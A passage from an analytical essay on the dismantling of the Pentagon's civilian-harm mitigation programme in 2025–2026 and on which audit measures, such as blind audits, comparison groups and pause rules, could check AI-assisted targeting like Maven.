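The United States had begun to build such a record. In August 2022 the Pentagon issued its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The plan led to dedicated staff at the regional commands and a shared data platform for tracking civilian harm, due to start running on 1 October 2025. The Army set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which once had 40 civilian employees and gave basic training to 212 people from the commands and other agencies, according to The Intercept (2026).

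The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress had been slow. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring, and the steering committee didn't assign responsibility for the plan's actions until December 2024.

That February, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department had already ended funding for the data platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. One regional command had largely given up its civilian-harm work by March 2025. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that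 reviews were under way, and did not accept that he needed a plan to ensure compliance.

The total number of staff lost is less certain. Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026) puts the number remaining at about two dozen. In a letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren, two members of Congress, cite reports that around 90 percent of the mission was gone. The two figures agree, but they may come from the same source.

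Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the program could be partly restored. One of the officers who advised keeping it was General Michael Kurilla, then head of Central Command, according to Raw Story's *‘Bombs away!’ Hegseth axed program that kept troops from killing civilians* (2026). Kurilla had championed AI targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps, so he evidently saw no conflict between fast targeting and a staff that checks for civilian harm.

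After the cuts, the Pentagon could still count its targets, but it was much less able to count the people it had killed by mistake. In May 2026, on the day the inspector general's report appeared, the American commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The unfunded database could have helped to corroborate those reports.

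### Which measures survive the objections

The objection that outcomes take too long to assess holds for individual strikes. In early 2025, U.S. Africa Command reported a new investigation into a strike near El Burr in Somalia, almost seven years after it happened. A commander choosing tonight's targets can't wait for that. But decisions about whether to buy, expand or restrict a targeting system take months, and counts of civilian deaths and enemy attacks can inform them even when many cases remain disputed. Harm per strike and military effect are therefore still useful for judging a system over a year.

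Secrecy is a stronger objection to public checks than to checks in general. A published target file could expose an informant, but a published error rate, such as 4 percent of audited files, would expose nobody. Auditors with clearances can check the files, and outsiders sometimes improve the checks. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command was re-examining several past attacks because of Airwars' findings. Secrecy doesn't rule out blind audits, as long as the auditors answer to someone other than the commander whose files they read.

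Audits of AI may still lack a comparison group. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, few were planned without it. The Pentagon could create a comparison group in peacetime by having one team prepare a random half of its candidate targets with Maven and the other half without it, then auditing both halves.

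A commander under attack has the best case for a quick measure. If rockets are landing on a city, the time it takes to find and hit a launcher matters a great deal, and the number of rockets still landing shows within hours whether the strikes are helping. Neither measure requires a daily total of targets of every kind. The age of the oldest essential fact can still be used here, because the software can display it beside each target at the moment of approval. Planted files can also be used, provided that reviewers working on an urgent threat don't receive them. The rejection rate doesn't work as a goal, though a sudden drop in it is a good reason for an audit.

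Hudson wants a measure that can halt targeting. He proposes something similar to the "error budget" that software companies sometimes set, a level of failure beyond which they release nothing new until they understand the problem. Grave civilian harm would lead to a pause, an independent audit and a public account. But staff who know that finding an error will halt their campaign have a reason not to find it. A rule that also required a pause when an audit was late, or when outside reports of deaths went unanswered, would remove part of that reason. The rule would be hard to follow during an enemy offensive, but much easier for planned strikes on buildings, which would still be there after a pause.
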